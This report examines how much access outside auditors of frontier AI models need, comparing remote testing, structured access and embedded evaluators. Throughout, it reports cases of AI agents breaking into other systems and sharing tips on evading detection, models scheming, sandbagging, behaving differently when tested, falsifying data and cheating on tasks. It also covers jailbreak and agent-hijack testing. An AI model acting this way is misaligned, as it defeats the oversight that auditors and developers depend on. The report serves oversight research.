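# How much on-site access frontier AI auditors need to catch problems

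## What auditors look for and the three ways to give them access

An AI auditor is a person or organisation outside an AI company that checks the company's models or safety practices. Most of the debate concerns frontier AI, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The few companies that build these systems keep much about them secret, including the training data, many internal test results and the weights (the numbers, set during training, that make up the model). So an auditor mostly learns what the company allows. It is an open question how much access an auditor needs to catch serious problems, and whether the auditor has to work in the company's offices.

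Until recently companies mostly offered remote testing. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders often got only the final checkpoint, the last version of a model saved during training, and got it shortly before the model's public release. That began to change in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would work with the company. Such outsiders, called embedded evaluators, work inside a company for weeks or longer, with access to some of its staff, systems and records.

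### What counts as a problem

"Problem" covers at least four different things here, and an audit that is good at finding one may be useless for another.

A dangerous capability is something harmful that a model can do, whether or not it ever does it. One example is breaking into other organisations' computers, which the agents that got into Hugging Face could plainly do. The difficulty for an auditor is the false negative, where a test misses a capability the model has. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may fail to answer a dangerous question because it lacks the knowledge or because its instructions forbid an answer, and the two can look the same from outside.

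A hidden tendency is something a model is inclined to do, and the standard worry is deception. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing for deception, uses the word "scheming" for an AI that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. Its paper *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) cites its 2024 finding that frontier models could do this in controlled settings. Tendencies are hard to test because a model may recognise that it could be under test, which is called evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, auditors learn very little from a clean result. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes an experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, that kept the tasks fixed and varied who the model appeared to be talking to. The answers tended to be more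 cautious when the model appeared to be talking to employees of AI labs. The effects were small on average, so the experiment gives reason to suspect that tests fail but does not prove it.

A weak safeguard is a protection that can be bypassed, such as a filter that blocks a question about nerve agents in English but allows it in another language. Brundage and colleagues report that outside testers from the UK and US governments found safety issues that developers fixed before releasing the models.

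Last, a company can fail in how it trains or uses a model. For example, OpenAI's agents took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it as a message board for tips on evading restrictions and detection. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also kept quiet about the episode. Testing the finished model would not show whether the company monitors its agents or whom it tells when they go wrong. Many of these failures happen during internal deployment, when a company uses a model in its own work, often before releasing it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation because a model can cause harm even if no customer ever uses it.

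Their own list sorts risks by the resulting harm: misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Sorting them by where the fault lies is more useful for deciding on access, because that determines where an auditor has to look.

### What each form of access allows

Remote API access, or black-box access, means sending inputs to a model over a network and seeing only its outputs. An API (application programming interface) lets a program send the requests, so an auditor can ask thousands of questions and score the answers automatically. The auditor can test for dangerous knowledge, try to get around the model's refusals, or simulate a workplace that tempts the model to misbehave and watch what it does. The auditor has to infer anything the outputs don't show directly. Tests cover only a small fraction of the possible inputs, and Charnock and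 colleagues note that the results therefore depend on how skilfully the auditor draws out the model's abilities. Auditors can also have little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, whereas the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

Structured access covers a wide range of arrangements that go beyond ordinary use but keep the model under the company's control. A company might supply a "helpful-only" version, which was never trained to refuse requests, so that refusals don't hide its knowledge. It might also show the raw chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. Both fit better under structured access because a company has to arrange them specially, although Charnock and colleagues classify them as black-box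 access, since the auditor still sees only text.

Some forms of structured access change what an auditor can measure. Log-probabilities, for instance, show the chance the model assigns to each possible next piece of text. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, an auditor who sees only outputs would need about 10,000 samples to see it once, while an auditor with log-probabilities can compute the chance of that answer directly. Fine-tuning, which is further training on data the auditor chooses, can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting does not.

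White-box access, the deepest kind, covers a model's weights, gradients or internal activations. Gradients measure how a result would shift if some input or weight changed slightly, and activations are the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer. An auditor can use activations to train a probe, a small classifier that detects a property such as lying from the model's internal state. Charnock and colleagues warn that deeper access makes the weights easier to steal unless the company adds controls, and that even log-probabilities can let a skilled outsider work out a model's size and architecture.

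Work inside the company can include all of this and adds the company itself as an object of study. A team from Apollo Research, six people for four months, will look at four matters within OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026):

- whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' controls;
- whether tests can provoke such subversion;
- whether it happens during internal deployment;
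- whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

Only the second resembles what a remote tester does. The first requires seeing how training works, and the third requires records of what models did in the company's own service. An embedded evaluator can also ask an engineer why a test was dropped or why nobody responded to an alarm, if the company lets them talk.

### How deep the access goes and where the auditor sits

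Arguments about "on-site access" tend to confuse depth, which is how much of the model, the records and the staff an auditor can reach, with place, which is where the auditor works. Either can quite easily change without the other.

Transluce's pilot with OpenAI shows that auditors can work on site without having full access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay at OpenAI's offices from early December 2026. The team gets a handful of models with raw chains of thought, including at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. It can also read selected internal evaluations, many transcripts from past training and test runs, and documents that argue for a model's safety. It can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says this is not comparable to "employee-level" access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;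 researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that none of OpenAI's four assessors can read the company's internal Slack, where employees message one another. Slack can be read from anywhere, so a remote auditor with access to it might well know more about a company than an on-site auditor without it.

Auditors can also get deep access without working on site. A company can offer some white-box tools through an API so that the weights never leave its servers, and Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine how to secure remote evaluations that go deeper than black-box testing. Auditors can get information about the company remotely as well. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR used unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. None of these requires being on site, and the interviews could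 be held by video call.

Being on site might by itself help auditors in less tangible ways, such as hearing a remark over lunch or learning that a document worth requesting exists. But the embedded arrangements of 2026 generally combine presence with deeper access and more time. If an embedded team finds something that remote testers missed, that alone doesn't show which of the three made the difference.

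### Why banks are the comparison

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators because bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. A better reason to look at banks is that they have a record, which AI companies lack, for comparing remote reporting with visits. US supervisors have used both on thousands of banks for decades, and the dates of bank failures are known, so researchers can check which gave better warning.

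The remote half relies on the Call Report, the financial statement that every insured US bank files each quarter, which shows what the bank owns and owes, what it earned, and how many of its loans are behind on payments. Supervisors use these filings and statistical models to watch banks without visiting them, which is called off-site monitoring. A computer compares a bank's financial ratios with those of similar banks, and a bad result can prompt a telephone call or an earlier visit. The method gives up-to-date information, is unintrusive and needs few staff, according to *Off-Site Surveillance Systems*, a chapter in a history of the 1980s and early 1990s banking crises by the FDIC, the agency that insures US deposits. Its weakness is that it depends entirely on figures the bank supplies, and those figures don't directly measure how well the bank is managed.

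An on-site examination is a visit in which supervisors read loan files, question managers and assign a rating. The loan files matter because a bank's Call Report filings give only totals. A bank may report a loan as sound when the file shows that the borrower is in trouble and nobody has valued the collateral for years. Examiners can then press the bank to recognise the loss. The FDIC chapter cites research that examinations make banks recognise losses sooner. Part of the filings' accuracy therefore comes from the visits, which makes it harder to compare the two.

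Bank examiners give each bank a CAMELS rating, a confidential score from 1 to 5 in which 5 is worst. The letters stand for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The S was added in 1997. Examiners score each component, then use their judgement to set the overall rating rather than averaging the scores. Researchers can use the rating as a convenient proxy for private supervisory information, which is what examiners know about a bank that its public filings do not show. They can add the rating to a forecast built from Call Reports and see whether the forecast improves.

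Bank supervisors once relied heavily on remote monitoring. After two large national banks failed in 1973 and 1974, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, set up a computerised monitoring system and changed its examination procedures. Its examinations fell by 47 percent between 1976 and 1977, and by the early 1980s the new computing power was helping to justify having fewer examiners. Then bank failures multiplied, and the FDIC chapter concludes that remote monitoring complements frequent visits but cannot replace them. That conclusion needs testing against figures, because the FDIC itself employs examiners and because the farm, oil and property busts would have caused many banks to fail under any kind of supervision.

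The comparison has limits, because bank examiners have legal powers, while the AI evaluators of 2026 came by invitation, on terms they negotiated with the company. A model might also behave better because it is being tested, a problem examiners don't have when they review loan files.

### Where the three views part

Supporters of remote testing, of structured access and of work inside the company disagree on these points:

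- whether the most serious problems appear in a model's outputs, in its internals or only in the company's conduct;
- whether clever prompting can catch a model that recognises a test;
- whether current methods for reading a model's internals are reliable enough to act on;
- whether tests just before release come too late, given internal deployment;
- whether deeper access is worth the risk of leaks and theft;
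- whether an auditor can trust records that the company has selected;
- whether evaluators who share an office with the staff stay independent of them;
- whether scarce experts do more good in one company for months or testing many models from outside.

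## The case for testing through a remote interface

Defenders of remote testing point out that a model does harm through its outputs, which include answers, code and the commands an agent sends to other software. An auditor can test whether a model will help someone build a weapon by asking it to. On this view, studying the model's internals is an indirect way to predict behavior that the auditor could observe directly.

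### O'Neil's defence of black-box audits

Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, made this case on her blog mathbabe in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a reply to a paper by Casper and colleagues that called black-box access insufficient for rigorous audits. She mainly argues that an auditor's job is to establish whether something is going wrong, and that other people then have to find out where and why. If a health company's algorithm treats black patients badly, the audit succeeds by showing that. She therefore doesn't mind that outsiders can't study a system's components separately or advise on repairs. She thinks an auditor who also gets paid for repairs has a reason to find problems, or to find only the fixable ones.

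Casper and colleagues also worried that an algorithm could pass statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning was flawed. O'Neil doesn't mind how an algorithm reasons as long as it passes consistently, preferably on many different tests. She thinks explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense, and that even the programmers don't really understand their systems. She responds to the objection that outsiders have to guess which inputs matter by saying that she uses all the historical data she can get and looks at how the system treated actual people.

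The argument depends heavily on that last answer, which doesn't carry over easily to frontier models. O'Neil gets her data from the company, sometimes because a regulator insists on it, so she already has more than a remote interface. An unreleased model has no history, and the nearest substitute is to have it replay old tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes having Astra redo the last step of 54,218 tasks from employees' past sessions with coding agents. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour, against 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the tasks came from OpenAI's own records, and a remote tester would have had to invent them.

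The other difficulty is that a frontier model, unlike a credit-scoring algorithm, might detect that it is being audited and behave differently. O'Neil's argument therefore works better for finding dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards than for finding hidden tendencies.

Outsiders have found problems by watching what a model does. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put Astra in simulations of difficult hacking exercises where internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by contributing malicious code to an open-source project and creating fake identities to deceive the developers. It attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. OpenAI had run a related test with planted targets outside the assigned task and recorded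 no attacks by Astra. AISI's result is limited because Astra often considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacks only when it is right about that, the runs are much weaker evidence about real systems. AISI was still investigating.

### Cost, secrecy and independence

Remote tests also take less staff time than the alternatives. Apollo Research is committing six people for four months to its work inside OpenAI, but it tested Astra from outside in three days. Anyone who keeps the test questions can run them again on the next model, and other people can run their own tests. Outside researchers, civil society groups and ordinary users typically have only black-box access, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026). Counting only deep audits would exclude all three groups.

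Their example of public scrutiny is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often than others. The developer replied that the tool met a different standard of fairness, under which a given score means the same risk for every group. Because the two sides disagreed about which standard to apply, access to the tool's internals probably would not have settled the dispute.

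Companies like remote testing because the weights stay on their servers. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that this isn't perfectly safe, because people can use an ordinary API to extract training data or to train a rival model on the outputs. Still, an auditor who sees only outputs can leak much less than one who has read the company's documents.

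The claim about independence is true mainly after release, when an auditor can test a model without an invitation. Before release, the company still chooses who gets access. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to give AISI early access to Claude Mythos 5.1, although it gave access to similar US organisations, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

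### How much access the companies themselves allow

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, set out its members' practices in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The paper describes three jobs outsiders can do: check the company's own evaluations, test the model with independent methods, and supply expertise the company lacks. It recommends giving them only "the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and weights. The Forum thinks a conclusion should inspire more confidence when several independent groups reach it by different methods, which is a good argument for an arrangement that many groups can use.

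However, the Forum doesn't claim that a plain API is enough for every job. For independent testing, it says that a representative version of the model and existing documentation may be enough, and that a version with limited safety training may help. Checking the company's own work requires more documentation: the test designs, the scoring rules and the reasoning that leads from the results to a claim of safety. The Forum also concedes that reviewing test designs can't catch mistakes made in running the tests.

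OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it similarly gives outsiders models that are ready or nearly ready for the public by default, and deeper access when an evaluation needs it. For GPT-5, the deeper access included early checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards and, for several organisations, the chain of thought.

OpenAI planned to publish the weights of gpt-oss, so the important question was how dangerous someone could make the model by training it further. OpenAI tested this itself and asked outsiders to review its methods and results, because few organisations outside the big companies have the infrastructure to repeat the experiment. The reviewers' comments led to changes in the final training process. But the reviewers judged the experiment from material OpenAI sent them, rather than testing the model's outputs themselves.

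Companies defend giving auditors remote access by default and more access when a test requires it. At present the company decides what a test requires, and much depends on who makes that decision.

### A remote test from start to finish

METR and SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol remotely, with some structured access, before its limited release in June 2026. OpenAI chose which versions to supply. METR (2026) received the final checkpoint through an API, along with the raw chain of thought and a "railfree" version, which is OpenAI's term for a helpful-only model. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, had several checkpoints. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives results for the checkpoint that OpenAI described as representative of the launch version, and for a railfree version of that checkpoint.

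The next decision was whether to leave the safeguards on. OpenAI turned off the filters that block hazardous biology questions before they reach the model, which left the refusals the model had learned in training. One of SecureBio's tasks was to design genetic sequences that get past the screening tools of companies that make DNA to order. The launch version refused. The railfree version set a new record on the task, mostly by using a known trick that would be inconvenient in practice. With only the launch version, SecureBio couldn't have told whether the model was unable to do the task or only refusing. In another SecureBio report, two models refused to answer 35 to 90 percent of the questions in some test sets.

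The safeguards had to be switched on for SecureBio to test them, which it did after the limited release. Sol answered 99 percent of the safe biology prompts correctly, but it refused only 66 percent of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90 percent. Remote testing is good at finding this sort of problem, since an auditor needs only the product and a list of questions.

Testers also have to choose the settings and the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and chances to retry. Brundage and colleagues want even basic API access to include control over settings such as how long the model reasons. The number of tokens (small pieces of text) the model is allowed to use can matter as much. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI cites an AISI hacking test in which raising the allowance from 10 million to 100 million tokens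 improved performance by up to 59 percent. Performance was still rising at the top of that range, so the score was only a lower limit on what the model could do.

Rate limits cap how many requests a tester can send, which limits how rare a behaviour the tester can detect. Apollo Research had access to Astra for three days, including two days of high-volume access. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, 0.17 percent, a tester with 100 runs would have an 84 percent chance of seeing no falsification (0.9983 to the power of 100 is about 0.84). GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, so a tester could have detected it with very few runs.

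An auditor then has to read what the model did, because the raw score can mislead. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. METR didn't consider either figure a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models, but it based that conclusion partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

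Testers finish by writing a report. OpenAI wants it to state the claim they were testing, the model version and safeguards, the budget, and how they checked for cheating and refusals, and OpenAI reviews it before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions because of this review, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block any that relied on non-public information.

### How long testers get

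Companies often don't publish how long they gave outsiders to test a model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled with Claude, lists the figures that companies and testers have disclosed. The table below uses its figures for every model except GPT-6 Astra, whose figure comes from OpenAI's system card.

| Model | Release | Tester | Time for access or testing |
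|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about a week |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or three weeks (METR's) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
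| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

The GPT-5 figure is consistent with the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which puts the longest continuous access for that model at two to three weeks. Every testing period in the table is shorter than the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice. The 2026 entries are short, but the testers differ and too few figures are public to call this a trend.

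### Two objections

One objection to remote testing is that the model a company supplies may not be the one people use. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, Apollo Research tested a "near-final" version of Astra, and SecureBio had to rely on OpenAI to say which version of Sol was representative. But remote tests are easy to repeat, so an auditor can run them again on the released model and compare the results. Retesting the released model doesn't help with models that a company uses only internally, and Apollo argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. However, an API can also provide access to unfinished models. For GPT-4o, according to miclchen, outside testers had snapshots from different stages of training starting about ten weeks before launch. A company could offer remote access to its internal models too, if it were willing.

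The other objection is that testers don't get enough time. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop. AISI couldn't finish its tests of how easily Astra, working as an agent, might evade monitoring. But companies can grant testers more days, queries and computing power without giving them any other access. Goyal and colleagues offer some support for this approach, finding that data and computing power can partly substitute for model access, though not for detecting manipulated answers.

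I think this reply is right about AISI's unfinished tests and only partly right about Apollo's test of Astra.

Apollo said Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way because the testing window was short and the model was aware of being tested. Astra expressed that awareness in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the maximum. With more time, testers could build more realistic scenarios, but they still wouldn't learn what the model does when it doesn't suspect a test. METR raises a related problem about Sol. If later models misbehave less, they may have become safer, or training may have taught them to evade the company's monitoring. METR says that checking this requires deep access to internal systems.

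## The case for structured access

A safer model and one that has learned to hide its misbehaviour could produce the same outputs, so more queries can't settle the question METR raised about Sol's successors. Supporters of structured access conclude that auditors need to see or change more than outputs. They add that the company can run the auditors' computations on its own servers and send back the results, so auditors don't need a copy of the weights or to work in the company's offices.

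### From research tool to audit standard

Structured access began as a way to help academics study models they couldn't inspect. By 2023 companies offered their best models mainly through APIs and chatbots, which kept outside researchers from examining the models' internals. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) asked what minimum access these researchers needed. They reviewed published papers and interviewed 12 AI researchers, seven of whom said that access strongly affected which projects they took on. Researchers also lacked basic information about the models. One author had attributed a model's behaviour to training on human feedback, and learned after publication that the model had received no such training.

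Evaluation needed less access than most other research. The interviewees thought ordinary queries were enough for many tests at the time, though they wanted to move beyond studying behaviour. Interpretability, the study of how a model's internals produce its behaviour, needed the most access. But one interviewee was fairly confident that no interpretability method could yet support confident claims about safety. In 2023, then, the case for giving auditors access to internals depended on methods researchers had yet to develop. Bucknall and Trager proposed a "research API" with output probabilities, fine-tuning, stable model versions and more information about training.

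Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to audits in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, the paper O'Neil was answering. They compare black-box testing to judging software without reading or changing its code. A tester can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input sets off. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

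The most useful idea for this debate in "Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" is "de facto white-box access", in which an auditor can run any process on a model but can't copy its parameters. According to the paper's comparison of techniques, this allows everything that full white-box access allows except copying. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to documents, code, training data and the results of internal tests. An auditor needs this separately, because even a complete set of weights doesn't explain why the company chose its training data.

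In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues turned these distinctions into a scale for dangerous-capability tests. The three papers don't independently support one another, since Bucknall also co-wrote the second and Casper also co-wrote the third.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues separate what an auditor can do with the model, what the company tells the auditor, and how long the work can take.

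Model access ranges from black-box through grey-box to white-box. Grey-box access gives the auditor limited information about the model's internals and lets them fine-tune it on chosen data. White-box access also lets them change activations and fine-tune with a custom loss function, the score that training is designed to reduce.

The company can disclose information about training data, deployment, its own tests and its safeguards, each in more or less detail. For training data, for example, it might provide only a list of the topics it excluded, estimate how much dual-use material (useful for both good and harm) got past its filters, or let the auditor query the datasets.

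As for time, the paper argues that auditors with three weeks or less usually have to rely on existing tests, and can't design new ones or repeat those that failed. The paper combines all this into three access levels:

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, raw chains of thought, filters on or off | AL1 plus fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over sampling, filter responses | AL2 plus full activations and gradients, custom loss functions, full access to filters |
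| Information | Training topics, standing instructions to the model, assertions about internal tests, details of safeguards | AL1 plus descriptions of test methods and non-public deployment settings | AL2 plus detailed contents of datasets, full internal test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

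Even AL1 is demanding: none of the outside tests in the previous section's table lasted long enough to meet it in full.

The suggested uses are partly circular. A company would need to know how much more capable its new model is before choosing an access level, which is one of the things outside auditors are supposed to check. A company that underestimates the model would also give auditors less access, making the mistake harder to correct.

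### What the EU code asks for

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that make general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice or, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), by another method. The European Commission's enforcement powers, including requests for access to models, were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) tells companies to give independent external evaluators adequate access, information and time. Access should include activations, gradients, chains of thought and the model versions with the fewest safeguards, "as appropriate". How much access evaluators get therefore depends largely on the code's definition of "appropriate", which allows for best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice means the methods that companies in the field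 accept as the best available, and the code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond best practice.

Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to more innovative methods. They put fine-tuning and log-probabilities in AL2 partly because companies had already offered them to some outsiders. They put white-box access in AL3 because, as far as they knew, no external evaluator had tried it on a closed model. They concede that the code is open to interpretation and that the levels will have to change.

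If a standard is based on existing practice, companies can keep it low by all refusing the same kind of access. AL1 may also be too low for a risky new model under the code as written. The code separately requires evaluations to be at least state of the art, and best-practice access may not be enough for an auditor to meet that requirement. Charnock and colleagues themselves say that best practice isn't necessarily enough to comply. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) suggests that governments issue guidelines on what counts as state-of-the-art access.

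The code also lets a company skip external evaluation if its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed a full assessment. A company can also skip it if it searched early and found no qualified evaluators, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

### What each technique can settle

A raw chain of thought can help an auditor tell a mistake from a deliberate act. If an agent reports false data, the output alone may not show whether it misread a file or meant to mislead. The reasoning may also show that the agent could have done a task and chose not to. The chain of thought helps only if it includes the considerations that matter, but a model can act on considerations that never appear there.

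Auditors can use versions without safeguards to check whether a model could have answered a question it refused, as SecureBio did with GPT-5.6 Sol. They can also test each part of a safety system separately. A product may combine the model's own refusals with one filter on questions and another on answers, and an outsider may not be able to tell which of them blocked a request. An auditor who can switch off a filter can find out whether the model would have refused anyway. If it wouldn't, the product's safety may depend on a single filter that an attacker could learn to evade. Apollo Research also expects versions without safeguards to reveal deceptive or power-seeking tendencies that safety training has suppressed but not removed.

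Fine-tuning lets auditors test what the model could do after a little more training. This matters most when customers can fine-tune the model themselves or download its weights, because they might undo its training to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning may also expose sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Bucknall and Trager mention the view that fine-tuning draws out what a model has already learned. But if the auditor's data taught the model the skill instead, a good result after fine-tuning is weak evidence that the original model was sandbagging. Auditors can reduce this problem by training on a few examples and testing on quite different ones.

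Output probabilities save repetitions for common answers as well as rare ones. Suppose a model picks the dangerous option in a multiple-choice question one time in five. From 100 samples, the auditor's estimate has a standard error of four percentage points, the square root of 0.2 × 0.8 / 100. If the model answers immediately, its probabilities give the figure in one query. For a longer answer, the auditor multiplies the probabilities of the successive tokens:

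P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × …

This gives the probability of one exact wording, but a model could phrase the same dangerous advice in many ways. If the model reasons before answering, the probabilities also depend on that reasoning, so the auditor still has to sample many chains of thought. Probabilities therefore save the most work on short, fixed answers, and less on the long agent tasks that worry people most. Charnock and colleagues think the work saved can partly make up for a short testing period.

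A probe trained on activations from known cases may reveal something the model represents but doesn't write, such as the possibility that it is being tested. An auditor who can also change activations can suppress the associated pattern and see whether the model behaves worse. Gradients speed up the search for inputs that defeat a safeguard because they show which changes to an input would bring the model closer to the forbidden answer. A tester who sees only outputs has to find those changes largely by trial and error.

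### Apollo's argument from evaluation awareness

Loss-of-control tests check for signs, such as deception, that people could lose the ability to direct or stop an AI system. Evaluation awareness is especially damaging to these tests because a deceptive model has a reason to behave well in any test it recognises.

The chain of thought helps evaluators as long as it shows when a model suspects it is being tested, but Apollo Research expects more capable models to conceal such suspicions better. It therefore wants outside evaluators to have access to raw chains of thought, activations, fine-tuning and model versions with fewer safeguards. Where there is reason to suspect sandbagging or evaluation awareness, it wants companies to provide activations by default, even if the model seldom mentions being tested.

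It also asks for "steerable endpoints" wherever a company has built the equivalent for itself. An auditor could use such an interface to turn down the model's internal representation of being in a test without receiving the weights. Anthropic did something like this in its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and found some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour.

Apollo's general rule is that outsiders should get access equivalent to whatever a company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that they don't need it. Regulators then wouldn't have to update a list of techniques every few months. The rule also weakens the complaint about engineering cost, since the company will have built much of the tooling already. But a company that never studies its model's internals wouldn't have to let outsiders study them either, so regulators would still need a minimum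 standard.

Apollo goes further than its evidence when it tells evaluators to assume that models are always aware of being tested and that this materially affects black-box results. In its experiment with OpenAI's o3, the model did take more covert actions after researchers removed its reasoning about being tested. The experiment relied on editing the model's chain of thought, which a company could allow without exposing activations. It is good evidence for structured access, but it doesn't show how much access to activations would add. Apollo also tests models for the companies and would benefit from the access it recommends, which is a reason to look for independent confirmation.

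### What government testers receive

The UK's AISI has had some of the deepest access that a company has described publicly. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what it provided for tests of its safeguards against biological misuse, which began in May 2025:

- prototypes of the safeguards that weren't public;
- helpful-only versions of the models;
- internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse;
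- the chains of thought of the models that monitor for misuse;
- the ability to have some protections switched off during testing.

OpenAI also disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts, which would otherwise have interrupted the attacks. It built custom configurations for the tests, and its team met with the AI Security Institute (AISI) about once a week. AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get around the safeguards on many different questions. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI changed its products, its enforcement and the training of its filters in response. AISI says that Anthropic also gave it non-public tools and details of safeguards.

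According to OpenAI, this access let AISI find some failures that ordinary attackers would have struggled to find. That seems plausible, but nobody ran the same tests without the access, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the testers' skill and the months they spent.

The American tests of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, also support the case for structured access. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access, which helped it understand the design, but it attacked the product after release. It found two new flaws and combined them with a method of hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using in that session. The testers' knowledge of conventional hacking probably mattered more than any access to the model's internals.

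CAISI had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, it later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The NIST announcement doesn't mention activations or fine-tuning, so the public record doesn't show government testers reaching AL3.

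These arrangements are voluntary, and AISI's access proved fragile in autumn 2026. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) covered September reports that AISI wouldn't get to test the two companies' new models. In October, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cited a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked companies not to share new models with AISI before release, but had now dropped the request. Britain's AI minister had already declined to rule out a law on pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

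Money also limits what testers can do with their access. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A centre with that budget might not be able to use AL3 access to every major model even if all the companies offered it.

### Trade secrets and engineering time

Companies worry that deeper access will leak secrets, and Charnock and colleagues agree it could. An auditor's fine-tuning data might show attackers how to remove safeguards, and a malicious auditor could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies might accidentally carry know-how from one to another.

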